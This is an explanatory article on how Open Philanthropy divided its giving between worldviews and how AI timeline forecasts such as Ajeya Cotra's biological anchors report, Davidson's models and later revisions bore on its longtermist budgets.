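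He also wanted to consider the "total value at stake". In his example, a funder has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's best opportunities, if B is correct, are 1,000 times as good as A's, if A is correct. Dividing the money by credence alone would give B 20%. In expected value, though, B's opportunities are 250 times as good as A's (0.2 × 1,000 = 200, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). If ten times the money does twice the good, as Karnofsky guessed in 2016, the split with the highest expected value gives B more than 99.9%. He planned to compromise between credence and expected value but gave no formula, so B's share could fall almost anywhere between 20% and 99.9%.

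His third consideration was fairness agreements, which built on the veil of ignorance from the 2016 essay. Longtermists and near-termists might have agreed in advance that whichever side found surprisingly good opportunities would get extra money. Open Philanthropy could honour that agreement as if the two sides had made it.

Karnofsky mentioned several formal methods for working out such agreements. Under minimax relative concession, the parties choose the division that minimises the largest sacrifice any of them makes, relative to what they could have hoped for. Variance normalisation rescales each worldview's values so that none dominates just because its numbers are bigger. A funder could also compensate for other philanthropists' giving. For example, if it found two worldviews equally appealing and 99% of the world's philanthropy followed one of them, it could give more to the other.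 Karnofsky felt "quite unsettled" about which method to use.

The fourth consideration was practical, and it was the reason for reserving money for science, policy and straightforward charity. To combine all four, Karnofsky suggested a spreadsheet in which staff would enter their credences and say which worldviews should benefit from fairness agreements. He still expected the result to depend on many subjective judgements.

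### How AI timelines could enlarge the longtermist bucket

Timelines affected the plan through fairness agreements. Karnofsky wrote that if Open Philanthropy's views on transformative AI were correct, the present would seem to be "something of an outlier" in opportunities to improve the long-term future. He also thought others were badly neglecting global catastrophic risks. Longtermists therefore had better opportunities than one might have expected beforehand, so a fair deal would give them more money. Good Ventures made the same argument but referred to recent advances in powerful technologies without mentioning AI.

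A forecast therefore helped determine how much money the longtermist worldview should get. People who expected AI soon would benefit if the longtermist bucket grew, but no part of it would be reserved for them. Each of their grants would have to do more good per dollar than the least valuable work the bucket would otherwise fund, in competition with work on pandemics, wars between major powers and AI that arrives later.

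Karnofsky did not say how much of the 50% depended on his beliefs about AI. He had other reasons for the large allocation, including that an enormous number of people might live in the future and that longtermism led to similar grants whatever one thought about animals. Readers can't tell from the post what the share would have been if he had thought transformative AI had a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 instead of at least 10%.

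Fairness agreements also need a baseline, because an opportunity is surprisingly good only compared with what someone expected. Suppose two people now agree that there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If one would have guessed 0.1% before looking into it, the large surprise could justify a big transfer to longtermists, while someone who would have guessed 10% could justify none. Karnofsky proposed imagining a deal made before anyone knew about the major catastrophic risks, but he did not specify what the parties would have expected.

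An early date could also make AI a concern for near-termists. A catastrophe in 2040 would fall well within their 50-year horizon, and Karnofsky noted that reducing a large enough risk could be worthwhile for people alive today. He also said near-termists might exclude benefits that depend on society changing radically, such as a population far larger than current projections. They could then count the deaths that AI safety work might prevent in 2040, but not the much larger civilisation that AI might make possible.

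### A deal triggered by the risk of collapse

Karnofsky illustrated these agreements with a deal between longtermists and near-termists. If the risk of permanent civilisational collapse in the next 100 years seems to rise above X%, the longtermist buckets would get more money than originally planned. If it seems to fall below Y%, the near-termist buckets would get more. He thought it was easy to imagine values of X and Y that would make both sides better off in expectation.

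For example, suppose longtermists and near-termists each have $50 million, high and low risk are equally likely, and four times the money does twice the good. Longtermist grants do four times as much good if the risk is high as if it is low, while near-termist grants are equally effective in both cases. The two sides agree that near-termists will pay longtermists $20 million if the risk is high, and longtermists will pay near-termists $30 million if it is low.

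| | Longtermist money | Near-termist money |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | $50 million | $50 million |
| Deal, high risk | $70 million | $30 million |
| Deal, low risk | $20 million | $80 million |

Before they know the risk, longtermists can expect to do about 7% more good by their own standard with the deal than without it, and near-termists about 2% more by theirs. Once the risk is known, one side always has less money than it started with and a reason to regret the agreement. Both sides are imaginary at Open Philanthropy, so Tuna and Moskovitz would have to enforce it.

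A new timeline estimate could trigger the transfer. Suppose X is 8%, transformative AI would have a 10% chance of causing a collapse if it arrived, and all other dangers add 2 percentage points to the risk. If researchers estimate a 40% chance of transformative AI within 100 years, the total risk is 6%. If they raise that estimate to 80%, the total risk rises to 10%, which is above X, so money moves to the longtermist buckets.

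However, a threshold for risk over the whole century is a poor way to detect changes in AI timelines. If a forecaster is sure that transformative AI will arrive within 100 years, moving the expected date from 2060 to 2035 leaves the risk unchanged, unless the earlier date makes AI more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. That shift would still matter a great deal for choosing grants. The deal also depends on the size of the danger, not on how much money can reduce it. If AI arrived too soon for new grants to help, longtermists would receive extra funding when it was least useful. Karnofsky's more general idea of rewarding surprisingly tractable opportunities avoids this problem, but tractability is harder to measure.

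Open Philanthropy did not specify values for X and Y. No known public version of the rule includes percentages, a method for estimating the risk, or an amount of money to transfer.

Even a large change in the forecast might not have moved money quickly. Open Philanthropy wanted to change its budgets rarely and to phase in major changes over several years, especially cuts. This would let specialist staff plan ahead and make most grant decisions themselves. So if AI spending had risen gradually after a new forecast, an outsider could not have told whether staff were slowly becoming more convinced or the funders had already decided on a larger share.

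### Inconsistent exchange rates

Sempere objects that fixed budgets waste chances to do better by every worldview's standard. The objection rests on the values a funder's choices imply. In Sempere's example, a funder buys 10 units of good in cause 1 with money that could have bought 2 units in cause 2, and buys 3 units in cause 2 with money that could have bought 5 in cause 1. The funder is acting as if a unit of cause 1 is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of cause 2.

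Suppose the next year cause 1 has worse opportunities and cause 2 has better ones. To use up its fixed budget for cause 1, the funder buys 2 units there with money that could have bought 3 in cause 2. It is now acting as if a unit of cause 1 is worth at least 1.5 units of cause 2. If it had moved one grant to cause 1 in the first year and one to cause 2 in the second, it would have gained 3 units of cause 1 and lost nothing in cause 2.

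The buckets in the 2018 plan were shares of capital, not fixed annual budgets, so the people in charge of a bucket could save money in a year with few good grants to make. If they did this well, their last dollar would do about the same amount of good every year, and the implied exchange rate between causes would stay fairly steady. But Open Philanthropy also wanted stable annual budgets for its specialists, which would make the exchange rate somewhat less steady.

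Worldviews could also trade with each other, for example through deals like Karnofsky's. Sempere accepted that trading could fix the flaw but considered it a hack, because the exchange rate would depend on arbitrary things such as each side's stubbornness or negotiating skill. He suspected that a funder would do better to decide how much it valued different outcomes and then equalise the value of the last dollar spent across causes and years.

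He admitted that this was not yet possible. In his view, people could estimate the value of global health grants fairly well, had only begun to do so for animal welfare, and had very rudimentary methods for speculative longtermist work. He thought better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. Such research would help with factual uncertainty, but it would not settle whether a funder should measure value in humans or in chickens. That choice was one of Karnofsky's main reasons for using buckets.

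Emily Oehlsen of Open Philanthropy later said that staff were unsure whether to equalise marginal returns between farm animal welfare and human-focused work or to continue with worldview diversification. She was answering a question about what Open Philanthropy would do if its estimates for the two areas differed by several orders of magnitude. If staff became confident that they should equalise returns, and the differences were large, she expected the allocation to change, though not immediately.

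The objection is harder to answer for buckets based on AI timelines, because people who disagree only about timelines already measure value the same way, by how much the chance of catastrophe falls.

### Diversifying without buckets

Buckets may also be unnecessary. Diminishing returns can lead a funder to diversify even if it simply maximises expected value, as Open Philanthropy argued in 2016.

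Diminishing returns are a weaker reason to split a budget when the options differ greatly in value. In the 80% and 20% example, they leave less than 0.1% of the money for the worldview with more credence. That is under $100,000 of a $100 million budget, which would barely pay for one specialist. Longtermists often think far more than 1,000 times as much is at stake in the future as in the present, so a funder who wants to spend substantial sums on both needs another reason, such as fairness, practicality or doubts about the scale itself.

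The differences between timeline scenarios are usually much smaller. In the earlier example of two projects, a funder that thought early and late AI equally likely, but valued success in the late case 50% more, still put 31% of its money into early projects. Karnofsky's case for buckets is strongest where one worldview would otherwise receive all the money, and a disagreement over whether AI will arrive in 2030 or 2060 seldom leads to that.

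### The division that did not arrive

In January 2018, Open Philanthropy hoped to complete a round of this exercise within a year and reach a working guess about the size of each bucket. It also planned to study how to handle moral uncertainty and write about population ethics, the question of how to value bringing new people into existence.

A year later, Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that staff had decided to keep more money in reserve while they sought greater clarity. They had been weighing larger budgets for near-termist causes against saving for longtermist work, which was less ready to use the money. The January 2018 post was still the latest extensive public update on how the organisation set priorities.

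In the same report, Karnofsky announced a new research function called "worldview investigations". Its staff would examine debatable beliefs that strongly influenced the choice of causes. His example was the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. The researchers were supposed to find the best arguments on both sides and expose them to criticism, as one would to improve a probability estimate. Despite the function's name, Karnofsky was not proposing to treat this belief as a worldview with its own money.

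The division was still unsettled at the start of 2020. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky repeated that more than half of all capital would probably go to longtermist giving, but said the organisation still needed a plan for dividing capital between longtermist and near-termist work. He called the worldview investigations crucial both to that decision and to choosing priorities within longtermist giving. A separate team under Alexander Berger was looking for near-termist grants better than GiveWell's top charities, which Karnofsky thought required different people and research.

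By then the worldview investigations team had found its questions much harder than expected and had dropped all but one, which was whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. A forecast was thus supposed to inform both the size of the longtermist bucket and the choice of grants within it, although Karnofsky did not say which results would make the bucket larger or smaller. Three reports on the question were in late stages of drafting.

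## The AI timeline reports of 2020 to 2023

Karnofsky put the researcher Nick Beckstead in charge of the worldview investigations and hoped to have thorough write-ups of one or two key beliefs by 2020. Karnofsky said it would be a major benefit if either the staff or the people who disagreed with them changed their minds. The "worldviews" included purely empirical claims, such as the claim that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. Open Philanthropy never created a bucket for either side of that disagreement.

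*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Open Philanthropy research analyst Ajeya Cotra, is the best-known attempt to test that claim. "TAI" stands for transformative AI. The draft ran to more than 200 pages with its appendices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, guessed in 2022 that the draft had greatly influenced AI safety researchers, although few people had read it in full. Cotra's colleagues Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson wrote companion reports.

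### A question about computation

Cotra asked when an AI project could afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model". She meant a single model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. Researchers measure the computation this takes in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

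She focused on computation partly because it is easy to measure and partly because it seemed to be the main obstacle. As Epoch AI explained, researchers had invented many successful AI methods decades before anyone had enough computing power to make them competitive.

The forecast combined four inputs:

- the computation needed to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020;
- the speed at which better algorithms would reduce that requirement;
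- the speed at which computation would get cheaper;
- the most that anyone would spend on one training run.

Cotra gave the first input as a probability distribution and mostly used fixed trends for the others. For example, the chance that a transformative model is affordable in 2040 is the chance that it requires no more computation than the richest project could buy that year.

### From the brain to a training run

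The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it as a reference point. In a 2020 report, Carlsmith estimated how much computation would match the brain's performance. He counted the signals that pass between brain cells through 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each active roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. He also scaled up from artificial systems that do the work of one part of the brain, and used the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

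Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was ten times higher, at 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process what a person could process in one second. Human inventions are often hundreds of times less efficient than their natural counterparts, which was a reason for a larger adjustment. One reason for a smaller adjustment was that a transformative model would not need every skill that helped human ancestors survive. Another was that DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar seemed roughly as sophisticated as a bee and used about as much computation as a bee's brain.

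She then estimated the cost of training with a formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

*F* is the computation per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* × *P*ᵅ is the number of data points the model must learn from. Cotra estimated this number from how existing models improve with size. *H* is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse.

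The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A program that predicts the next word of a text gets immediate feedback on whether it was right. Cotra thought models trained on such short-horizon tasks could probably automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the work people did, including customer service and routine office tasks. But she expected that a transformative model would need to be able to learn unfamiliar jobs or fields of science about as efficiently as a person. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job based on language.

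Evolution selected animals for their ability to learn, with each generation lasting months or years. Cotra therefore took a horizon of similar length as a naive default for training a model to learn efficiently. Such training can be expensive even for modest skills. By her formula, training a small model to master a new video game as quickly as a person would have cost about $200 million, assuming an hour of play per data point.

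She also described ways to shorten the horizon. People could reward actions immediately if they expected good results later, or a model could learn short steps of verbal reasoning and combine them into long arguments. AI developers have since relied heavily on both methods.

### Six anchors

Cotra considered six hypotheses about the computation required and gave each a weight, rather than committing to one way of comparing a machine with a brain.

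| Hypothesis | What determines the requirement | Median requirement in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | One second to 17 minutes of experience per data point | 10³² | 15–20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
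| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁷ | 15–20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the three neural network hypotheses a combined weight of 65%. Some summaries of the draft list 20% for the short horizon and 15% for the long, while others list the reverse. She reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

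The lifetime and evolution hypotheses differ by a factor of ten trillion. A brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years, roughly ten times what it took to train AlphaStar. If that much training computation were enough, AI should already have been close to transforming the economy in 2020, so Cotra raised the lifetime estimate and still gave the hypothesis little weight. For the evolution hypothesis, she assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm.

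### One path from start to finish

The following simplified calculation uses Cotra's central figures and a horizon of 1,000 subjective seconds, the border between short and medium.

A model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters if it resembled existing neural networks. Cotra's values for the scaling formula were *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which imply about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. At 1,000 subjective seconds per data point and 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, training would take about 6.5 × 10³³ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took a few times 10²³ FLOP, so this run would be roughly 20 billion times as large.

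Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years. At one halving every 2.5 years, it would fall to about 1.6 × 10³³ FLOP by 2025. She also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. A dollar bought around 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so it would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. The largest training run would cost $1 billion by then, so it would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The requirement would still be about four million times larger.

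Closing the four-million-fold gap takes about 22 doublings. Cotra expected spending to double about every two years from 2025, which adds half a doubling a year. Cheaper computation and better algorithms each add 0.4, for a total of 1.3 doublings a year. At that rate, the gap closes in about 17 years and the model becomes affordable around 2042. The training run would cost about $350 billion, just under Cotra's long-run spending ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy's annual output.

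A longer horizon makes the date later, and progress slows once spending reaches the ceiling. After combining all the hypotheses, Cotra estimated an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, about 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052.

Developers who can pay for a training run also need data and suitable training tasks, and regulation or a global catastrophe could delay them. But they might also find a cheaper method, or build a system that changes the world without having the full range of human skills. Cotra thought these considerations roughly balanced, and rounded her median for transformative AI itself to 2050. She considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest. She put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, which supported Karnofsky's 2016 claim that it was at least 10%.

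### Rival views in one distribution

Cotra assigned probabilities to six competing hypotheses. Someone convinced that only long-horizon training would work could change that hypothesis's weight in her public spreadsheet and get a later date, but they received no money to spend on that assumption. The report produced one probability for each year, which a grantmaker could use to compare projects aimed at different dates. It did not give early and late AI separate measures of success. Cotra did not say how much funding should shift if the forecast changed.

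Open Philanthropy did not officially adopt Cotra's forecast. She wrote that the draft did not represent the organization's "institutional view" and asked readers not to circulate the main graphs without their context. Staff could therefore use her model while disagreeing with the date she forecast.

Some of those disagreements were hard to resolve. In the question-and-answer session *AMA*, Cotra (2021) gave three reasons why two people might have different AI timelines. One may know more facts, such as the likely speed of new computer hardware. One may have modeled something the other only guessed at, such as AI companies reinvesting their revenue. Or they may have different intuitions about how much weight to give a debatable hypothesis.

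Cotra thought most large, lasting disagreements about AI timelines were of the last kind, and often depended on dozens of other differences in outlook. She was replying to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median was then about 2032. She suspected that he gave less weight than she did to long horizons and more to the chance of a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

This makes timeline views look more like worldviews than they would if people disagreed only about a date. Cotra still proposed to handle these disagreements through argument, bets on nearer events, and surveys of people whose judgement the other person trusted. She thought the difference between 2032 and 2050 would matter to Open Philanthropy's priorities, and said staff were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines.

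### Davidson's forecast without computers

Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" estimated the chance of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, from little more than how long researchers had been trying to build it. The method treats each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, as a trial that could have succeeded. Each failure slightly lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed.

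Suppose the chance in the first year was one in 300. After 64 years of failure, the method gives a chance of one in 364 for the next year and about 4% for the 16 years to 2036. The result is higher if trials are counted by the number of researchers or the amount of computation, because both were growing quickly. Davidson's central estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

His estimate was lower than Cotra's 15%, but AGI is a stricter standard than transformative AI, and he deliberately left out evidence such as the recent success of large language models. His method was mainly useful for checking the intuition that AGI within 15 years was too strange to take seriously. Someone who gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance would need a specific reason to be so confident.

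### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years after posting the draft, Cotra (2022) moved her personal median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to about 35%.

One reason was that she had begun to picture a lower threshold for transformative AI. A system that could automate much of AI research might be enough, because it could help build the more capable systems that would transform the rest of the economy. She had also come to think that models might not need long-horizon training in how to learn, which made the short-horizon hypothesis, with its lower compute requirements, more plausible. Deep learning had also continued to improve as models grew, sometimes surprisingly fast.

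Cotra also corrected her hardware figures. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that she had based the original price on an outdated chip, when a newer one was two to three times as powerful. Large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and they kept their chips busy about half the time, rather than the third she had assumed. Together, these corrections mean that a dollar buys 6 to 13.5 times as much computation. Cotra's figure for 2025 rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. At the combined rate of progress in her model, this increase brings every date forward by about two and a half years.

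One change pointed the other way. After a fall in technology shares, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was somewhat less likely.

### Davidson's model of takeoff

Cotra's model treated AI progress as something people pay for and did not explicitly include AI speeding up its own development. Davidson added this effect in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing some human work to doing all of it. In his model, AI systems that automate part of the economy attract more investment and take over some of the research on chips and algorithms. Both effects make further improvements come sooner.

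To estimate the length of takeoff, Davidson compared a system that could do a fifth of human tasks with one that could do all of them. His central estimate was that the second would take 10,000 times as much "effective computation", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. He expected AI to go from doing a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. The median date for AGI moved from 2053 in Cotra's model to 2043 in Davidson's.

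A short takeoff also makes forecasting errors more harmful for a funder. By Davidson's central estimate, a foundation that waits to expand its spending until AI does a fifth of all jobs would have about three years left, which is too little time for many of the projects described earlier, such as founding a research field or completing a PhD.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, criticized the entire method because he didn't believe the computation in a brain, or in the evolution of brains, could be used to estimate how much a very different kind of machine would need. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988, when he used the brain's processing speed to predict human-level AI by 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040.

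Yudkowsky also expected someone to discover a new approach to AI, and thought a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent such a discovery. He thought Cotra's median was too late because, if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers had decades to find something better. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander found the first two objections persuasive but thought they mostly made the forecast less certain. The argument about new approaches was stronger because it suggested that the forecast was too late.

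Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky was mostly criticising assumptions Cotra had not made. Her report did not claim that developers would build transformative AI by training one huge model, or that it would arrive as soon as they could afford to do so. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called her forecast the most informative one he knew. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he argued that the method was useful for setting limits on the date.

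The case for this is that training one enormous model is a brute-force approach. If it will work eventually, the date when someone can afford it is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives, since a cheaper approach could only bring it sooner. This is a reply to people who thought transformative AI was centuries away. But Cotra's curve also gave a probability for 2030, which a funder can't work out from an upper limit of 2050.

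Events have supported Yudkowsky's view that Cotra's forecast was too late. Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that a median in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, and that most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He attributed the faster progress mainly to deep learning, the approach Cotra had assumed, and thought no change had been large enough to count as a new paradigm.

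That judgement depends partly on how one classifies "reasoning models", which since 2024 have improved their answers by doing more computation after training. Alexander considered them a relevant but minor change. They fit part of Yudkowsky's argument, because they improved performance in a way that Cotra's model did not measure. But they are still neural networks trained with enormous amounts of computation, which was her central assumption.

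### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with trends measured by Epoch AI and compiled by the analyst John Crox in 2025. Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months.

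Cotra thought progress would be slower towards transformative AI than on image recognition, because researchers could aim directly at a narrow image recognition test, while nobody could yet measure progress on training a transformative model. So she lengthened the halving time to between two and three years. The algorithms in leading AI systems actually improved threefold each year, so the requirement halved about every eight months. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains, so Cotra had adjusted the figure in the wrong direction. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the others.

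| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later evidence | Effect of the error on her date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2–3 years | Halves about every 8 months | Too late |
| Computation per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in her own 2022 revision | Too late |
| Largest training run by 2025 | $1 billion | Perhaps $400 million, for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | Slightly too early |
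| Length of training runs | Left out | Companies trained for longer | Too late |

The simplified path can show how much the growth rates matter. It started in 2025 with a four-million-fold gap, which shrank by a factor of about 2.5 a year under Cotra's assumptions. Epoch AI's figures imply a factor of 10.7 a year, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient each year.

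| Growth rates used from 2025 | Combined yearly growth | Model affordable in |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.5 times | 2042 |
| Cotra's, with the measured rate for algorithms | 5.6 times | 2034 |
| Cotra's, with the measured rate for physical computation | 4.8 times | 2035 |
| Both measured rates | 10.7 times | 2031 |

Alexander mainly blamed algorithms, but on this path the slower assumed growth in physical computation matters almost as much. The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra because her slower spending trend began in 2025, while most of the measured trends describe the earlier period of rapid growth, which she had predicted fairly well. Keeping up the measured rates until 2031 would also be extremely expensive.

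When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's takeoff model, the model's date for full automation of the economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034. His final estimate of about 2030 also relied on a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research. There was much less evidence for this guess than for the growth rates.

Forecasters with strong track records did worse than Cotra on some of the same inputs. Hadshar compared Cotra's figures with those of about 30 such "superforecasters" from a 2022 tournament. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and real spending had passed that by 2023. With their forecasts for prices, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model gives a median date for transformative AI of about 2090. When asked directly, they put the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as economic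 growth above 15% in a year, at less than 4%. Algorithmic progress was the only input on which they were more optimistic than Cotra.

### What remains uncertain about the anchors

The growth rates are easier to check than the amount of computation that transformative AI requires. Alexander judged the horizons with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take a person. In early 2026 the best systems were approaching tasks that take a day, and in November METR reported that public models had reached tasks of up to 27 hours. Alexander ruled out Cotra's shortest horizon because AI had passed tasks of a few seconds without transforming the world. He thought horizons of years were probably unnecessary too, since people can divide most long projects into shorter tasks.

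However, METR's measure differs from Cotra's, which describes how much experience a model needs in training before it gets useful feedback. A model trained mostly on short tasks may learn to complete long ones, and Cotra had listed this generalisation as a reason the horizon might be short. Success at day-long tasks is therefore better evidence that training does not need very long horizons than that short ones are insufficient.

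In 2021, Kokotajlo asked Cotra what would have been wrong with her forecasting model if transformative AI arrived in 2025. She answered that the necessary horizon would probably turn out to be about one word, and the AI model about 30 times smaller than she had assumed. She also said she would have underestimated the chance of a very sudden takeoff. She didn't mention faster algorithmic progress, but she was explaining a much larger error than her forecast now seems to have made.

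In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander also passed on reader David Schneider-Joseph's criticism of how Cotra compared brains with machines. Cotra had estimated how far human technology lagged behind nature partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argued that those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence of how good AI algorithms were in 2020. Yet Cotra's model needs that 2020 starting point to apply any rate of algorithmic progress. If her adjustment for the lag was wrong by a factor of ten, every neural network estimate was wrong by more than that, because a larger network also needs more data.

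The anchors may have been roughly right anyway. Alexander thought the most plausible estimate was the one that assumed a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He found that using only that estimate barely changes the result, because the very high and very low hypotheses cancel out. He could not tell whether this came from sound method or luck.

Cotra's curve was also too narrow, so it gave too little probability to the near future. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out in his review that she used fixed values for hardware and algorithmic progress when she should have used ranges. Ranges would have raised the probability of both early and late dates. Her best guess gave AI only an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. In the earlier example of two projects, a funder who accepted that figure and maximised expected value would spend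 less than 1% of the budget on work that is useful only if AI arrives by then.

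## How timeline estimates entered longtermist spending decisions

In January 2021, four months after posting her draft forecast, Ajeya Cotra publicly described how Open Philanthropy used such estimates. She first did so in a podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. A few days later she answered written questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

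### No buckets for early and late AI

One reader asked Cotra whether Open Philanthropy divided its capital further within its main areas, for example between short and long AI timelines. She replied that it had no "firmly-articulated" divisions beyond the three worldviews of 2018. Grants within a worldview could still differ in ways that were hard to measure, such as how soon staff would learn whether a grant had worked, and these differences could affect how much money each grant got.

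Daniel Kokotajlo asked Cotra how useful it was for someone like him to research timelines. He suspected that moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 would matter little, because people choose what to work on mainly by tractability, neglectedness and personal fit. Cotra thought he might be right about many individual careers, but she said the difference would change Open Philanthropy's priorities.

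The two answers suggest that staff considered timelines when deciding how to spend shared money. A new forecast could change what Open Philanthropy funded, but no budget belonged to people with a particular forecast.

The phrase "firmly-articulated" doesn't rule out that staff made a point of funding some work for each scenario without writing down a rule. The reader asked in a follow-up whether they diversified implicitly in this way, but Cotra had stopped taking questions by then.

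She also told 80,000 Hours that the three buckets were being replaced by a less theoretical system of perhaps 10 or 20 buckets. Staff would estimate the cost-effectiveness of each in its own units, consider its less measurable qualities, and "argue really hard" about how much to give it. One longtermist bucket might pay for faster vaccine manufacturing, which is easy to explain and gives quick feedback. Another might help untested people get machine learning degrees to try AI safety research, where funders have few experts to rely on and are more likely to fool themselves. Her examples differed in type of work and quality of evidence, and none depended on a date for transformative AI.

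### Two budgets that depended on the forecast

Cotra confirmed that AI timelines mattered for AI's share of longtermist money and, less directly, for longtermism's share of the total. She considered the date of transformative AI the most urgent of the factual questions that could affect how Open Philanthropy divided its planned expansion.

A forecast could affect longtermism's share through the fairness agreements described earlier, which require a baseline expectation for each worldview. As the baseline, Cotra preferred what the staff of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had expected when they started, around 2010. A worldview would get more money if its opportunities had turned out better than they had expected.

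Staff could also agree in 2021 to give longtermists more if AI risk later proved larger or easier to reduce than they thought at the time. Cotra suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money by fairness agreements, so even a dramatic new forecast could have redirected only part of the total through them. She was describing her own rough notes and did not say that Tuna and Moskovitz had accepted them.

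### The last longtermist dollar

For choices within longtermism, Cotra was trying to estimate the value of the last dollar spent. Making a grant now is better than saving the money only if the grant does more good per dollar than that last dollar would.

Longtermists and near-termists each had their own last dollar. Cotra explained that near-termist staff would decide how much to spend on basic science by comparing it with the near-termist last dollar. GiveDirectly set a lower limit on that dollar's value, because it gives cash to very poor people and could absorb all of Open Philanthropy's money. Its recipients were about 100 times poorer than the average American, so staff counted each dollar given to them as doing about 100 times as much good as a dollar given to an average American.

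Cotra looked for a longtermist equivalent. AI was a poor candidate because few people worked on AI risk and their research was cheap. Biology is expensive and employs many people, so she considered a programme to speed up the response to new diseases. Developing a vaccine or antiviral took several months to a year, and she thought heavy spending on broad-spectrum vaccines, rapid detection and stockpiles could cut this to a month or a few weeks.

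Her estimate assumed civilisation would eventually learn to do this anyway. If philanthropy brought the date forward from 2041 to 2040, it would remove some fraction of one year's risk of an existential biological catastrophe. Dividing the cost by the reduction in risk gave about $200 trillion per "world saved". At that price, $1 billion buys a one in 200,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Cotra considered this good value because she reckoned $200 trillion was less than two years of world economic output.

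The project was partly a test of whether longtermists could use all of Open Philanthropy's money. If they could find nothing useful to fund, the case for giving their worldview a larger bucket would be weak. The estimate did not change immediate spending plans, because staff were finding fewer longtermist grants than they wanted to make. Cotra had also meant it to be conservative, and believed AI work was more cost-effective at the time.

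She had begun a second estimate for AI, which built on her timelines research. She imagined ten programmes that would each take a tenth of the money, rather than one enormous programme. She did not give a figure for this estimate in the interview.

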